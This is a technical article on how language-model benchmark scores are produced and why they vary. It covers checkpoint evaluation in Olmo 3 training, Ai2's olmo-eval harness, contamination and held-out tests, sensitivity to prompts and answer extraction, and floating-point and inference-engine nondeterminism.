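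While training a 7B model, a team can copy it at regular intervals, train each copy briefly while lowering the learning rate to zero, and score the result. Ettinger and colleagues found that this took too much compute at 32B, so they instead averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart and scored the averaged model.

Averaging the scores themselves also helps. Heineman and colleagues tried to predict from unfinished runs which training data would give the best final results. At almost every point in training, a running average of past scores predicted the final ranking of the data better than the latest score alone.

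### Testing data for midtraining

For midtraining, the Olmo 3 team tested individual datasets with short training runs it calls microanneals. A standard microanneal continues training a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of the candidate dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text. The comparison run uses 10 billion tokens of web text, so both runs get the same amount of training. For mathematics alone, the team considered 25 sources in 80 microanneals and settled on five.

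One candidate consisted of multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from Reddit discussions. It raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. The drop may be noise, since two later midtraining runs of the 32B model that differed only in their random seeds scored 66.8 and 65.4 on the mathematics average.

Datasets that help individually can interfere with each other when combined, so the team also ran five rounds of full-length tests on mixtures of 100 billion tokens. The average on Base Main rose from 49.7 in the first round to 53.1 in the fifth. The team gave the resulting models a quick round of post-training and tested them again to see whether the gains would last.

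A microanneal also showed that training data can interfere with scoring. When the team included chat data with its special markers, the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to zero. The model had started to write the markers in its answers, and the program that extracts answers could no longer read its output. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46.02. Ai2 kept the data and removed the markers.

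### Post-training

Evaluation takes a larger share of the computation after the base model is finished, because reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. Ettinger and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens. Evaluation used between 10 and 20 percent of their computing budget while they developed the 7B post-training recipe.

The developers tested data for this stage by adding up to 100,000 examples of one kind to a fixed base of 100,000 and training a model on the combined set. Examples of following precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, which tests that skill, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a programming score from 35.4 to 25.0.

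For the first step of post-training the 32B model, the team trained with four learning rates in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. The team used benchmark scores to narrow the choice, but also read the models' answers to a set of informal questions before deciding, so another group could recompute every benchmark score and still select a different checkpoint.

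### How olmo-eval organizes repeated tests

A team that tests this frequently needs to change one part of an evaluation without disturbing the rest. Ai2 built the evaluation harness *olmo-eval*, released in June 2026, for this purpose. It extends OLMES, which Ai2 designed mainly to make finished models comparable.

An evaluation in olmo-eval starts with a task, which specifies the dataset, the prompt and the scoring. A named variant changes some of those settings without copying the whole task. For example, "humaneval:3shot:bpb" is the "humaneval" task with three worked examples and scoring in bits per byte. A variant can also fix the random seed that selects the examples, so that every checkpoint gets the same ones.

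A suite groups tasks and specifies how to average them. The README for Ai2's *olmo-eval* shows why the averaging rule matters. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on HumanEval and 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on three versions of MBPP in different programming languages. The mean of the four scores is 0.575. If the suite first averages the three MBPP scores and gives that result the same weight as HumanEval, the overall score is 0.65.

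A separate runtime policy specifies the inference engine, any tools, the scaffold for tasks with several steps, and any second model that grades answers. Ai2 calls only this part the "harness." Because the policy is separate, a team can test a checkpoint on factual questions, add a search tool, and run the same questions again with the same scoring. Any change in the score then comes from the new runtime policy or from run-to-run variation.

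By default, olmo-eval sends questions to the model directly. It starts a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, only for benchmarks that need one. It stores the configuration and results of every run, including the individual answers, in one format. Benchmarks with their own software can keep using it, and olmo-eval converts their results to the same format.

Developers can use the stored answers to compare two checkpoints question by question. Suppose the score on a 1,000-question benchmark rises from 60 to 61 percent. The new checkpoint may have gained ten correct answers and lost none, or gained 110 and lost 100. The average is the same in both cases, but the first is much stronger evidence of improvement. The program also reports a standard error and a minimum detectable effect with each score, so developers can see how large a difference must be to stand out from noise.

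This structure makes tests repeatable only if a team fills in the relevant settings. A file in the repository fixes the versions of the software packages, but the field for the dataset's version is optional and empty by default. If that field is left empty and the dataset's owner changes the questions, two runs with the same task name could use different questions.

Ai2 contrasts olmo-eval with Harbor, an open framework for evaluating agents. Harbor runs every benchmark in a container, a sealed package of files and software, and requires extra verification when someone adds a benchmark for publication. The controlled environment helps outsiders rerun a benchmark. But containers take time and computing resources, and they add little to a multiple-choice test that a team runs on every checkpoint. olmo-eval's method is lighter, but more of the surrounding software can differ between machines.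 Ai2 favours its own tool for everyday development, but doesn't claim that it is better for publishing agent benchmarks.

### What other developers' checkpoints reveal

The Stanford-led Marin project and the Swiss project Apertus also publish fully open models, so Ettinger and colleagues could run their own tests on each stage of those models. Token counts in the table are cumulative, and the mathematics score is the OlmoBaseEval average.

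| Model and checkpoint | Tokens (trillions) | Mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B, Phoenix | 11.1 | 11.2 | 58.5 |
| Marin 8B, Starling | 12.4 | 40.5 | 67.8 |
| Marin 8B, Deeper Starling | 12.7 | 39.4 | 67.7 |
| Apertus 8B, phase 3 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 58.3 |
| Apertus 8B, phase 4 | 13.5 | 26.0 | 63.3 |
| Apertus 8B, phase 5 | 15.0 | 29.3 | 65.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, pretraining | 5.9 | 23.5 | 62.3 |
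| Olmo 3 7B, midtraining | 6.0 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, long documents | 6.05 | 54.4 | 66.9 |

Much of the mathematical ability of Marin and Olmo 3 appeared late in training. Olmo 3 gained 36 points in math during midtraining, which used less than 2 percent of its training tokens. Someone who had only the finished weights could easily attribute that gain to pretraining or the architecture.

The table also shows why comparisons between base models need care. Two models labelled "base" may have had quite different training. Olmo 3 lost five points in mathematics when it was trained to handle long documents. Marin had not gone through such a stage when Ai2 tested it, and Apertus mixed long documents into its last phase. Developers of open-weight models also differ in when they add this stage. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Meta extended Llama 3.1 to long documents before midtraining,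 the Qwen team did so afterwards, and GLM 4.5 reached that stage only after its first round of fine-tuning.

For some open-weight models, outsiders can't measure how much post-training added to the scores. Alibaba, for example, released the post-trained Qwen3 32B but not the base model they would need for comparison.

### Does repeated selection inflate the scores?

A team that makes hundreds of decisions using the same benchmarks will tend to get higher scores on them, even if the model improves less in other respects. Part of this effect is luck. If 80 datasets are equally good and random error typically shifts each score by one point, the highest score will be about 2.4 points too high on average. A fresh run would reveal most of that error.

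Rerunning an evaluation can't reveal that training data suits the test too closely, because the higher score will appear every time. Ai2 generated its TinyMATH dataset from the training problems of the MATH benchmark. Per billion tokens, TinyMATH raised MATH scores far more than any other source the team tested, but it lowered MMLU scores. Ettinger and colleagues warn of "overcooking", where specialization reduces broader ability.

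Training data can also contain test questions. The Olmo 3 team searched its midtraining data for matching text and found complete validation or test sets in some existing datasets. After the team removed the matches, scores fell on Minerva MATH and two reading benchmarks, DROP and SQuAD, but rose on GSM8K, which had leaked completely. Marin's developers had seen the same pattern and suggested that it arose because the leaked questions were in a different format from the test.

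To check whether its gains generalized, Ai2 held out four benchmarks and did not run them on the Olmo 3 base models before release. This table compares the 32B model with its predecessor on related development and held-out tests.

| Test | Role | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 32B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics average | Development | 53.9 | 61.9 | +8.0 |
| DeepMind Math | Held out | 22.0 | 29.6 | +7.6 |
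| Code average | Development | 20.5 | 39.7 | +19.2 |
| LBPP (programming) | Held out | 8.2 | 21.8 | +13.6 |
| Science multiple choice | Development | 75.3 | 74.5 | −0.8 |
| MMLU Pro | Held out | 46.9 | 49.7 | +2.8 |

The improvements in mathematics and code extend beyond the tests that guided development. The smaller gain on LBPP may mean that the code average is somewhat inflated, but the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't measure any inflation.

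Comparisons with other developers' models are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B and Olmo 3 32B are almost level on the mathematics average, at 62.0 and 61.9, but Llama leads by 40.3 to 29.6 on DeepMind Math. Repeated selection might explain this, but the average and DeepMind Math also evidently measure somewhat different skills. Gaperon 24B, another fully open model, scores 28.3 on DeepMind Math, almost as high as Olmo 3, but only 20.7 on the mathematics average. Meta may also have used DeepMind Math during development, in which case it was not a held-out test for Llama.

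*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's report on the generation before Olmo 3, recommends that developers keep some benchmarks unseen and state which ones they monitor. Even when developers state this, it can be hard to keep the two groups separate. BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, is the fourth held-out benchmark for the Olmo 3 base model, but it is also in the post-training suite. Because the team used post-training results to check its midtraining mixtures, BBH may have influenced the base model indirectly.

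## How far do prompt and scoring choices move a score?

Changing the wording of a prompt, or the rule for reading an answer, can move a model's score by less than one point or by more than fifty. The biggest swings occur when a model has to answer in a few tokens and the harness accepts only one form of reply. Scores seem to vary much less for reasoning models that write at length before answering, though there is less evidence for them.

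### Twenty-six versions of one test

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open-weight chat models the same 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Each answered every question in 26 configurations, always at temperature zero, and the configurations differed along three axes:

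- **Option order:** the original order or one of five fixed shuffles.
- **Prompt format:** options labelled with plain letters, letters in parentheses, or digits, or a longer instruction with lettered options.
- **Scoring method:** generation or likelihood. For generation, the model wrote up to eight tokens and a program looked for a letter or digit. For likelihood, the program used the completion format with two slightly different prompts.

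Four prompts in six orders make 24 generation configurations. Option order has no effect on the completion format, so likelihood adds only two more.

Google's Gemma4-31b scored from 31 to 89 percent depending on the configuration. Even the steadiest model's score varied by more than 18 points. Four of the 12 models ranked first in at least one configuration, and eight reached the top three. Mixtral-8x7b ranked 11th in the reference configuration, which used plain letters in the original order, but first in another.

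| Configurations | Number | First place | Winning score (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letters | 6 | gemma4-31b in all | 87.3–88.6 |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | gemma4-31b in all | 81.5–82.5 |
| Longer instruction | 6 | gemma4-31b in four, qwen3-14b in two | 74.2–75.4 |
| Digits | 6 | qwen3-14b in all | 60.1–62.8 |
| Likelihood, completion format | 2 | llama3.3-70b in one, mixtral-8x7b in the other | 60.5–61.0 |

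Reordering the options moved the winning score by three points at most, while changing the prompt moved it by more than 25. To compare the effects of option order, prompt and scoring method, Parupudi varied one at a time, held the other two at their reference settings, and counted the questions that a model answered correctly in every setting. The models averaged 75 percent in the reference configuration. On average, they answered 60 percent of questions correctly in all six orders, 40 percent with all four prompts, and 31 percent with both scoring methods. By this measure, the scoring method mattered most on average and for nine of the 12 models.

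### Where the gap between two models comes from

Parupudi also asked which questions produce the gap between two models next to each other in the ranking. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and unstable otherwise.

In the reference configuration, gemma4-31b beat llama3.3-70b by 176 questions. Only 75 of the 3,679 questions were stable for both models, and these accounted for one question of the lead. The other 175 came from questions that were unstable for at least one model. Ten of the 11 neighbouring pairs had a gap, and unstable questions accounted for an average of 95.7 percent of the gap. On the stable questions, five of the 11 pairs had identical results, four differed on a single question, and two had differences that cancelled out.

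Parupudi correctly concludes that the stable questions do not support the ranking of neighbouring models. But the test was almost certain to give that result, because two models can differ on a stable question only if one gets it right 26 times and the other gets it wrong 26 times. Guessing also makes questions unstable. Every option appears first in at least one of the six orders, so a model that always answered "A" would have no stable questions. The unstable group therefore includes both questions where the format interfered and questions where the model didn't know the answer.

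One unsuitable configuration is also enough to make a question unstable. Gemma4-31b got only 3.7 percent of the questions right in all 26 configurations, yet it led in all six plain-letter configurations by at least 158 questions. Because that lead held under every shuffle of the options, it is probably not due to chance, even if it rests on unstable questions.

Counting the configurations in which the lower-ranked model wins is a better way to judge whether a ranking can be trusted. Qwen3-14b ranked just below gemma4-12b but beat it in 21 of the 26 configurations. Llama3.2-3b never beat mixtral-8x7b, the model above it.

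### What remains without the likelihood configurations

Many evaluators would reject the two likelihood configurations and let a chat model write its answer instead. Parupudi acknowledges that those two configurations produced the lowest score of any model and accounted for much of the scoring axis's effect. The paper's appendix lists the winner and runner-up in every configuration, so readers can check some results with those two excluded.

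- The number of models that reach first place falls from four to two, gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b. The other two had won by only one and three questions.
- Gemma4-31b's score still moves by at least 36 points. In one of the digit configurations the runner-up scored 52.5 percent, and gemma4-31b finished below it.
- Switching from letters to digits still changes the winner in most cases, and it does so in all six orders when the letters are plain.
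- Qwen3-14b still beats gemma4-12b in at least 19 of the 24 remaining configurations.
- The prompt becomes the most important axis, because the likelihood configurations were the only test of the scoring method.

The appendix does not recalculate the 95.7 percent figure for the 24 generation configurations, but anyone could do so from the published results for each question.

The two likelihood configurations also changed the prompt, because the completion format hides the list of options from the model. Llama3.3-70b scored 22 points lower in them. Gu and colleagues used likelihood scoring for both formats, and Llama 3 70B still lost 25 points on ARC-Challenge when they switched from letters to completion. Much of the effect that Parupudi attributes to scoring may therefore come from hiding the options. Comparing the probabilities of the letters would have separated the effect of scoring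 from the effect of hiding the options.

The digit result has a similar weakness. No model scored above 63 percent with digits, but the analysis marks a reply wrong if the program can't parse it, so it doesn't show how many of the lost points come from wrong answers. The appendix mentions no chat template, and a chat model that receives plain text may not start its reply with a bare digit. The program for letters could make the opposite mistake, because it converts the reply to capitals before looking for a separate A, B, C or D and can therefore count the word "a" as option A.

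### One character between the examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as the separator between worked examples in a prompt, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign. They tested four open-weight chat models with EleutherAI's harness and changed only the separator. The table gives the difference in points between the best and worst characters. CommonsenseQA is a set of questions about everyday knowledge.

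| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

The small differences on ARC-Challenge may be due to the format. The harness runs that benchmark from the ARC-Easy file, which compares answer texts, so the model doesn't have to learn from the examples to reply with a letter.

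Su and colleagues write that the choice of character can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU scores support this only if each model can use a different character. When the three smaller models all use the same character, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters, Gemma leads with five, and Llama never leads.

Telling the model which character separated the examples raised Qwen's average MMLU score from 49.7 to 63.9 percent and reduced the gap between its scores with the best and worst characters to about 16 points. The two Llama models' averages rose by about three points, but their gaps hardly changed.

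### Rewording the questions

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, changed the questions themselves. They took 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard and had one language model rewrite them, for instance by swapping names or retelling the problem for a farmer. A second model discarded versions whose correct answer had changed, which left about 20 per problem. A third graded the answers of the eight open-weight models being tested.

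Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4 percent of the GSM8K problems in their original wording. It solved 38.2 percent of them in every wording and 99.2 percent in at least one. Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between these last two figures averaged 74.7 points.

No single wording would produce either extreme as a score. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of solving each problem in any given wording, and its errors are independent. It would score about 95 percent with any one wording but solve all 20 versions of only 36 percent of the problems, which is close to Phi-4's lower figure.

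Adding white space turned 11.7 percent of correct answers into wrong ones, and breaking a problem into a series of questions did so for 48.9 percent. The most damaging changes were largely the same across models.

However, no person checked the rewordings or the marking. The paper prints an abridged example of the most damaging change. The printed text asks about the thickness of four books but gives no measurements, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. If the full version also left out the measurements, Phi-4 was right and the rewording was faulty.

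Qwen3-8B's result is also suspicious. The model solved 48.0 percent of the original GSM8K problems in this study but 93 percent in Verma's test, so the set-up may have cut off or misread many of its answers. When Thakur and colleagues used other models to rewrite the problems, check them and mark the answers, the share of problems that went from right to wrong in at least one rewritten version fell from 45.9 percent to about 35 percent. The study shows that individual answers often change with the wording, but its exact figures are uncertain.

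### Four prompts for GPQA-Diamond

Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmark tests, found a much smaller effect. It compared how four software libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each.

| Library | What the prompt asks for | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness | Step-by-step thinking | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, with the answer on the last line in a set form | 0.5 |
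| OpenAI's gpt-oss code | The final answer as a letter | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | The answer on the last line in a set form | 0.5 |

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, set to reason at length. The model's average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

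Six points on this benchmark is only 12 questions, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of a few points, though it would have revealed swings like those of gemma4-31b. The test covers only one model and one benchmark, but Epoch AI also reports that developers' published GPQA-Diamond scores match those from independent runs.

### When the prompt matters most

Base models apparently need a question format they have learned, but they can handle variations on it. In Gu and colleagues' tests, many could answer questions by completing the text but not by giving the letter of an option, and modest changes in wording and punctuation made little difference.

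With chat models, problems often arise when the harness expects a short reply and the model writes a longer one. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 open-weight models for the final answer alone. On GSM8K, 43 percent of the replies ran past 16 tokens, and most of the long ones contained reasoning. Some wordings of the request produced this more often than others, and accuracy was higher with those wordings. When the researchers wrote the opening of the answer for the model and stopped it after 16 tokens, average accuracy stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 percent across six wordings. Accuracy on short answers can thus be insensitive to wording if the opening of the answer is fixed.

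Strict answer extraction can produce even larger swings. In Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, five chat models scored 71 to 90 percent on ARC-Challenge when they answered directly, but 10 to 20 percent when the prompt asked them to reason first. The marking program checked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or the start of its last line. Changing only the program largely restored the scores.

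Fine-tuning can make this problem worse by tying a model to one prompt. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to recommend one of five actions for a planned product change. It scored 73 percent with the prompt used in training. With a general prompt it scored zero, because it gave answers such as "rollback" that were not on the list. The test had only 11 cases, but the difference is too large to be chance.

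Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models with 12 prompts. With likelihood scoring, Gemma 2 9B's results on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the prompt. When it wrote its answers and another language model judged them, it averaged 90 percent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across the prompts.

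A model judge isn't always necessary. On competition mathematics, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings about as consistent as the judge's. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also shows that small changes to a judge's prompt can shift its scores.

An average score can stay steady even when many individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark some of Gemma 2's replies. On GPQA-Diamond, only 52 percent of the questions had the same result with all 12 prompts, but gains and losses on the others largely cancelled out in the average.

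The prompt can still affect scores even when answer extraction is robust. In two tests that ask a model to classify a short passage, Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the passage, and accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points. The same change shifted scores on two reasoning benchmarks by at most about six points.

Larger models are not reliably less sensitive to these choices. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable link between size and sensitivity in ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 70B's scores varied the most of the four open models in the separator test. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and its MMLU score varied by only 1.2 points across the same 30 separator characters, so training probably affects sensitivity more than size does.

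### One format or many?

A team can fix one format for every model, as OLMES does for each benchmark's prompts, or it can test models in several formats and average the results. A fixed format takes less compute and is easy to repeat, but it can determine which model ranks first. In Parupudi's test, a leaderboard with plain letters would always put gemma4-31b first and one with digits would always put qwen3-14b first, so both results would be reproducible even though they disagree. A team also can't simply pick a format that suits every model. An exclamation mark between examples gave three of the four open models in the separator test their best MMLU score, but it gave GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, its third-lowest score of 30.

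Averaging reduces the influence of any one format, but it can't remove a difference that affects all of them. Ariel and colleagues used 24 random prompt templates to measure how much each model gained from writing out its reasoning. Switching from one template to another usually didn't change which of two models gained more; the result was the same for 92 to 96 percent of pairs. The researchers then compared two ways of getting the direct answer used as the baseline, which were asking for it and writing its opening for the model. Even after they averaged over the templates, the two methods gave different results for about 20 percent of pairs on GSM8K. An average also depends on which formats are included. If half of Parupudi's configurations had used digits, qwen3-14b would have done better overall.

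Using 24 templates on every question takes 24 times as much computation as using one. Dividing the questions among the templates takes less. Ariel and colleagues tried this in small trials, using 100 questions, to choose which models should write out their reasoning. They didn't know which of two baselines would apply later. On all four benchmarks, dividing the questions between the baselines led to better choices in the worse case than using either one throughout.

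A fixed format is usually better for comparing successive checkpoints of one model, as long as the model has already learned to use it. Ranking models from different developers requires several formats, because the choice of a single format can determine which model comes first. Neither approach corrects a scoring program that misreads answers, so a team should first count unreadable replies separately from wrong ones. Parupudi published such a count for every question but left its analysis to future work.

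## Why does one set of weights answer differently on different software and hardware?

A team can keep the weights, prompt, marking program and temperature the same and still get different answers when it repeats a test. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but the computer still rounds the numbers it uses to calculate each token's probability. This rounding depends on the hardware, the software and even the number of other requests the server is handling. Inference engines also apply default settings that users may not know about, and these can change a score much more than rounding does.

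### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store a model's numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Many open models run in BF16, a 16-bit format so coarse that the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the same three numbers have two different sums.

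| Order of addition | After the first step | Result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

The exact sum, 1.0043, is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1. In the second row, the computer adds each small number to 1 and rounds the result back to 1. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives about 1.0043 in either order. A language model adds thousands of numbers to compute each intermediate value, so the order of addition often affects the last digits.

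### How other people's requests change the order

Horace He argues in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that the programs that calculate a model's probabilities almost never add results from a graphics chip's (GPU's) many processors in the order they arrive. A GPU that multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time. The unpredictable order in which processors finish is therefore rarely the reason that answers vary, though it is a common explanation.

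According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is batch size. An inference engine processes several requests together, as a batch, to make full use of the GPU. If the batch is large, each processor can add up all the numbers for one request in order. If the batch is small, this would leave some processors idle, so the software splits each sum among several processors and then combines the partial sums. That changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

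The batch size on a shared server depends on how many people are using it, so the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. This happens even though the server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same set of requests.

The way an engine divides up a prompt has a similar effect. Suppose it processes tokens in blocks of 32 and has already stored its calculations for the first 80 tokens of a 128-token prompt. Some software handles the 80 stored tokens and the 48 new ones separately, which takes five blocks instead of the four needed for the whole prompt at once. This is one way that prefix caching could have caused the changes in wording that Verma measured on GSM8K.

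### One changed token

A rounding error matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues report that a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" was ahead, with 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent for "know". Each new word depends on the text before it, so after one word changes, the rest of the answer can differ too.

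Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Changing one component of an engine can change far more answers than rerunning the same setup. Verma switched vLLM between two programs for attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. With Qwen3-8B, 55 percent of the answers to 256 GSM8K problems changed, compared with less than 1 percent when the same program ran again. The score moved from 90.2 to 92.6 percent, a difference of six problems, which is too few to show that one program is better. In agents, which act on their own earlier output, a small early difference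 can grow over many steps.

### How far precision moves a score

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running four models at temperature zero on twelve set-ups, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points. AIME 2024 and MATH500 are sets of competition maths problems, and FP16 is a 16-bit number format with finer steps than BF16.

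| Model | BF16, AIME | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, which gives a rounding error more chances to change a token. The largest figure, 9.15 points, amounts to fewer than three problems, because AIME 2024 has only 30. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point, even though more than 90 percent of its answers differed somewhere between set-ups. With FP32, only 2.2 percent of its answers differed.

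Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the timing of parallel processes. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation as an example of a view it rejects. The experiment can't settle the disagreement, because changing the batch size or the hardware would alter the order under either explanation.

FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues also propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation. It uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 percent of answers differed between set-ups. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method with less overhead that brings the answers from different formats closer together. It slows small batches by less than 4 percent but does not guarantee identical answers.

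Averaging repeated runs is an alternative to higher precision. When Yuan and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7 and averaged 64 runs of AIME, the first model's score varied between set-ups by only 0.37 points in BF16 and by 0.74 points in FP32, so with that much averaging the higher precision no longer helped.

### Fixing the order

Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests arrive together. For most operations, it divides the work the same way at every batch size, even when another way would be faster. Attention needs more care because texts vary in length. Ordinary software might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 to keep four processors busy, then use a different number of pieces when the server is busier. Batch-invariant software instead fixes the piece size, for example at 256 tokens, so the same text is always split into three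 pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With this software, all 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical, because the rounding errors are the same every time, though no smaller. Thinking Machines Lab's early version took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B, while ordinary vLLM took 26.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown for SGLang, another widely used engine. Its deterministic mode was 34 percent slower on average with two of the three attention programs it supports, and 45 to 55 percent slower with the third. In one test, LMSYS mixed prompts of different lengths cut from the same text. Over 50 trials, ordinary SGLang gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt length, while the deterministic mode gave only one output for each length. Users can also set a random seed for each request, which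 makes answers repeatable at temperatures above zero.

Support has since widened. In 2025, SGLang's mode did not cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes an example with one. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* listed an Nvidia H100 or newer Nvidia chip as a requirement, while the current version also includes older Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel. The current version lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss-120b and OLMo 2 1B, but still describes the feature as a beta.

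Prefix caching, which stores the opening that prompts share, can affect speed more than the slower arithmetic does. Benchmarks with worked examples repeat the same opening in every prompt, and in one of Verma's tests, caching a shared opening of about 3,000 tokens made 40 requests between 5.4 and 8.3 times faster. SGLang's deterministic mode allows prefix caching with some attention programs but not with FlashInfer, so the choice of program can determine how much speed is lost in getting repeatable results.

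Batch-invariant code can still give different results on another type of GPU or with another version of the underlying software. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that splitting a model across a different number of GPUs can also change the output, because the GPUs combine their partial sums differently.

The code can also have faults. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first version on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines. They had not tested the model for which vLLM's developers claimed success. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a failure in one of vLLM's own tests, which checks that a method for speeding up generation leaves the answer unchanged. With batch invariance switched on, the test passed on other hardware but failed intermittently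 on Nvidia's L4 chips. A team that needs identical outputs therefore has to check for them on its own machines.

Deterministic inference is most useful for tracing a bug or confirming that a software update has left results unchanged. It helps less in deciding which of two checkpoints is better. Because their weights differ, they will still pick different tokens when the top candidates are nearly tied, and some of the gap between their scores will be due to chance.

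### What happens when the engine changes

Inference engines differ in more than rounding. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compares the scores of five models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on five engines with their scores on Hugging Face's Transformers library. The researchers used temperature zero, FP16, one type of GPU and one request at a time, and applied each model's chat template themselves. These are the GSM8K results for the two models that varied most.

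| Software | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.5 | 84.2 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 84.2 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 84.2 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 84.5 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 74.3 |

vLLM gave the DeepSeek model 78.3 percent, so without LMDeploy and Ollama the engines agree to within about a quarter of a point. Pape and colleagues traced most of the remaining gaps to two defaults. Ollama added its own start-of-text marker to prompts whose template already supplied one, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Removing the extra marker raised that model's score by 7.4 points in Ollama and 4.7 in LMDeploy.

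Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Solutions to mathematics problems have to repeat numbers, so the penalty can easily cause errors. Switching it off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points. For Llama, the two corrections add up to 10.0 points, about equal to the whole gap.

Other differences remained after these corrections, but they had no consistent direction. Turning off prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 3.5 points (seven questions) in Ollama and lowered it by half a point (one question) in llama.cpp. Pape and colleagues also found that when two tokens had exactly the same probability, LMDeploy picked whichever one its parallel processes happened to return. Unpredictable timing can therefore still affect the choice of token, although Thinking Machines Lab rejects it as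 an explanation for differences in the calculation of probabilities.

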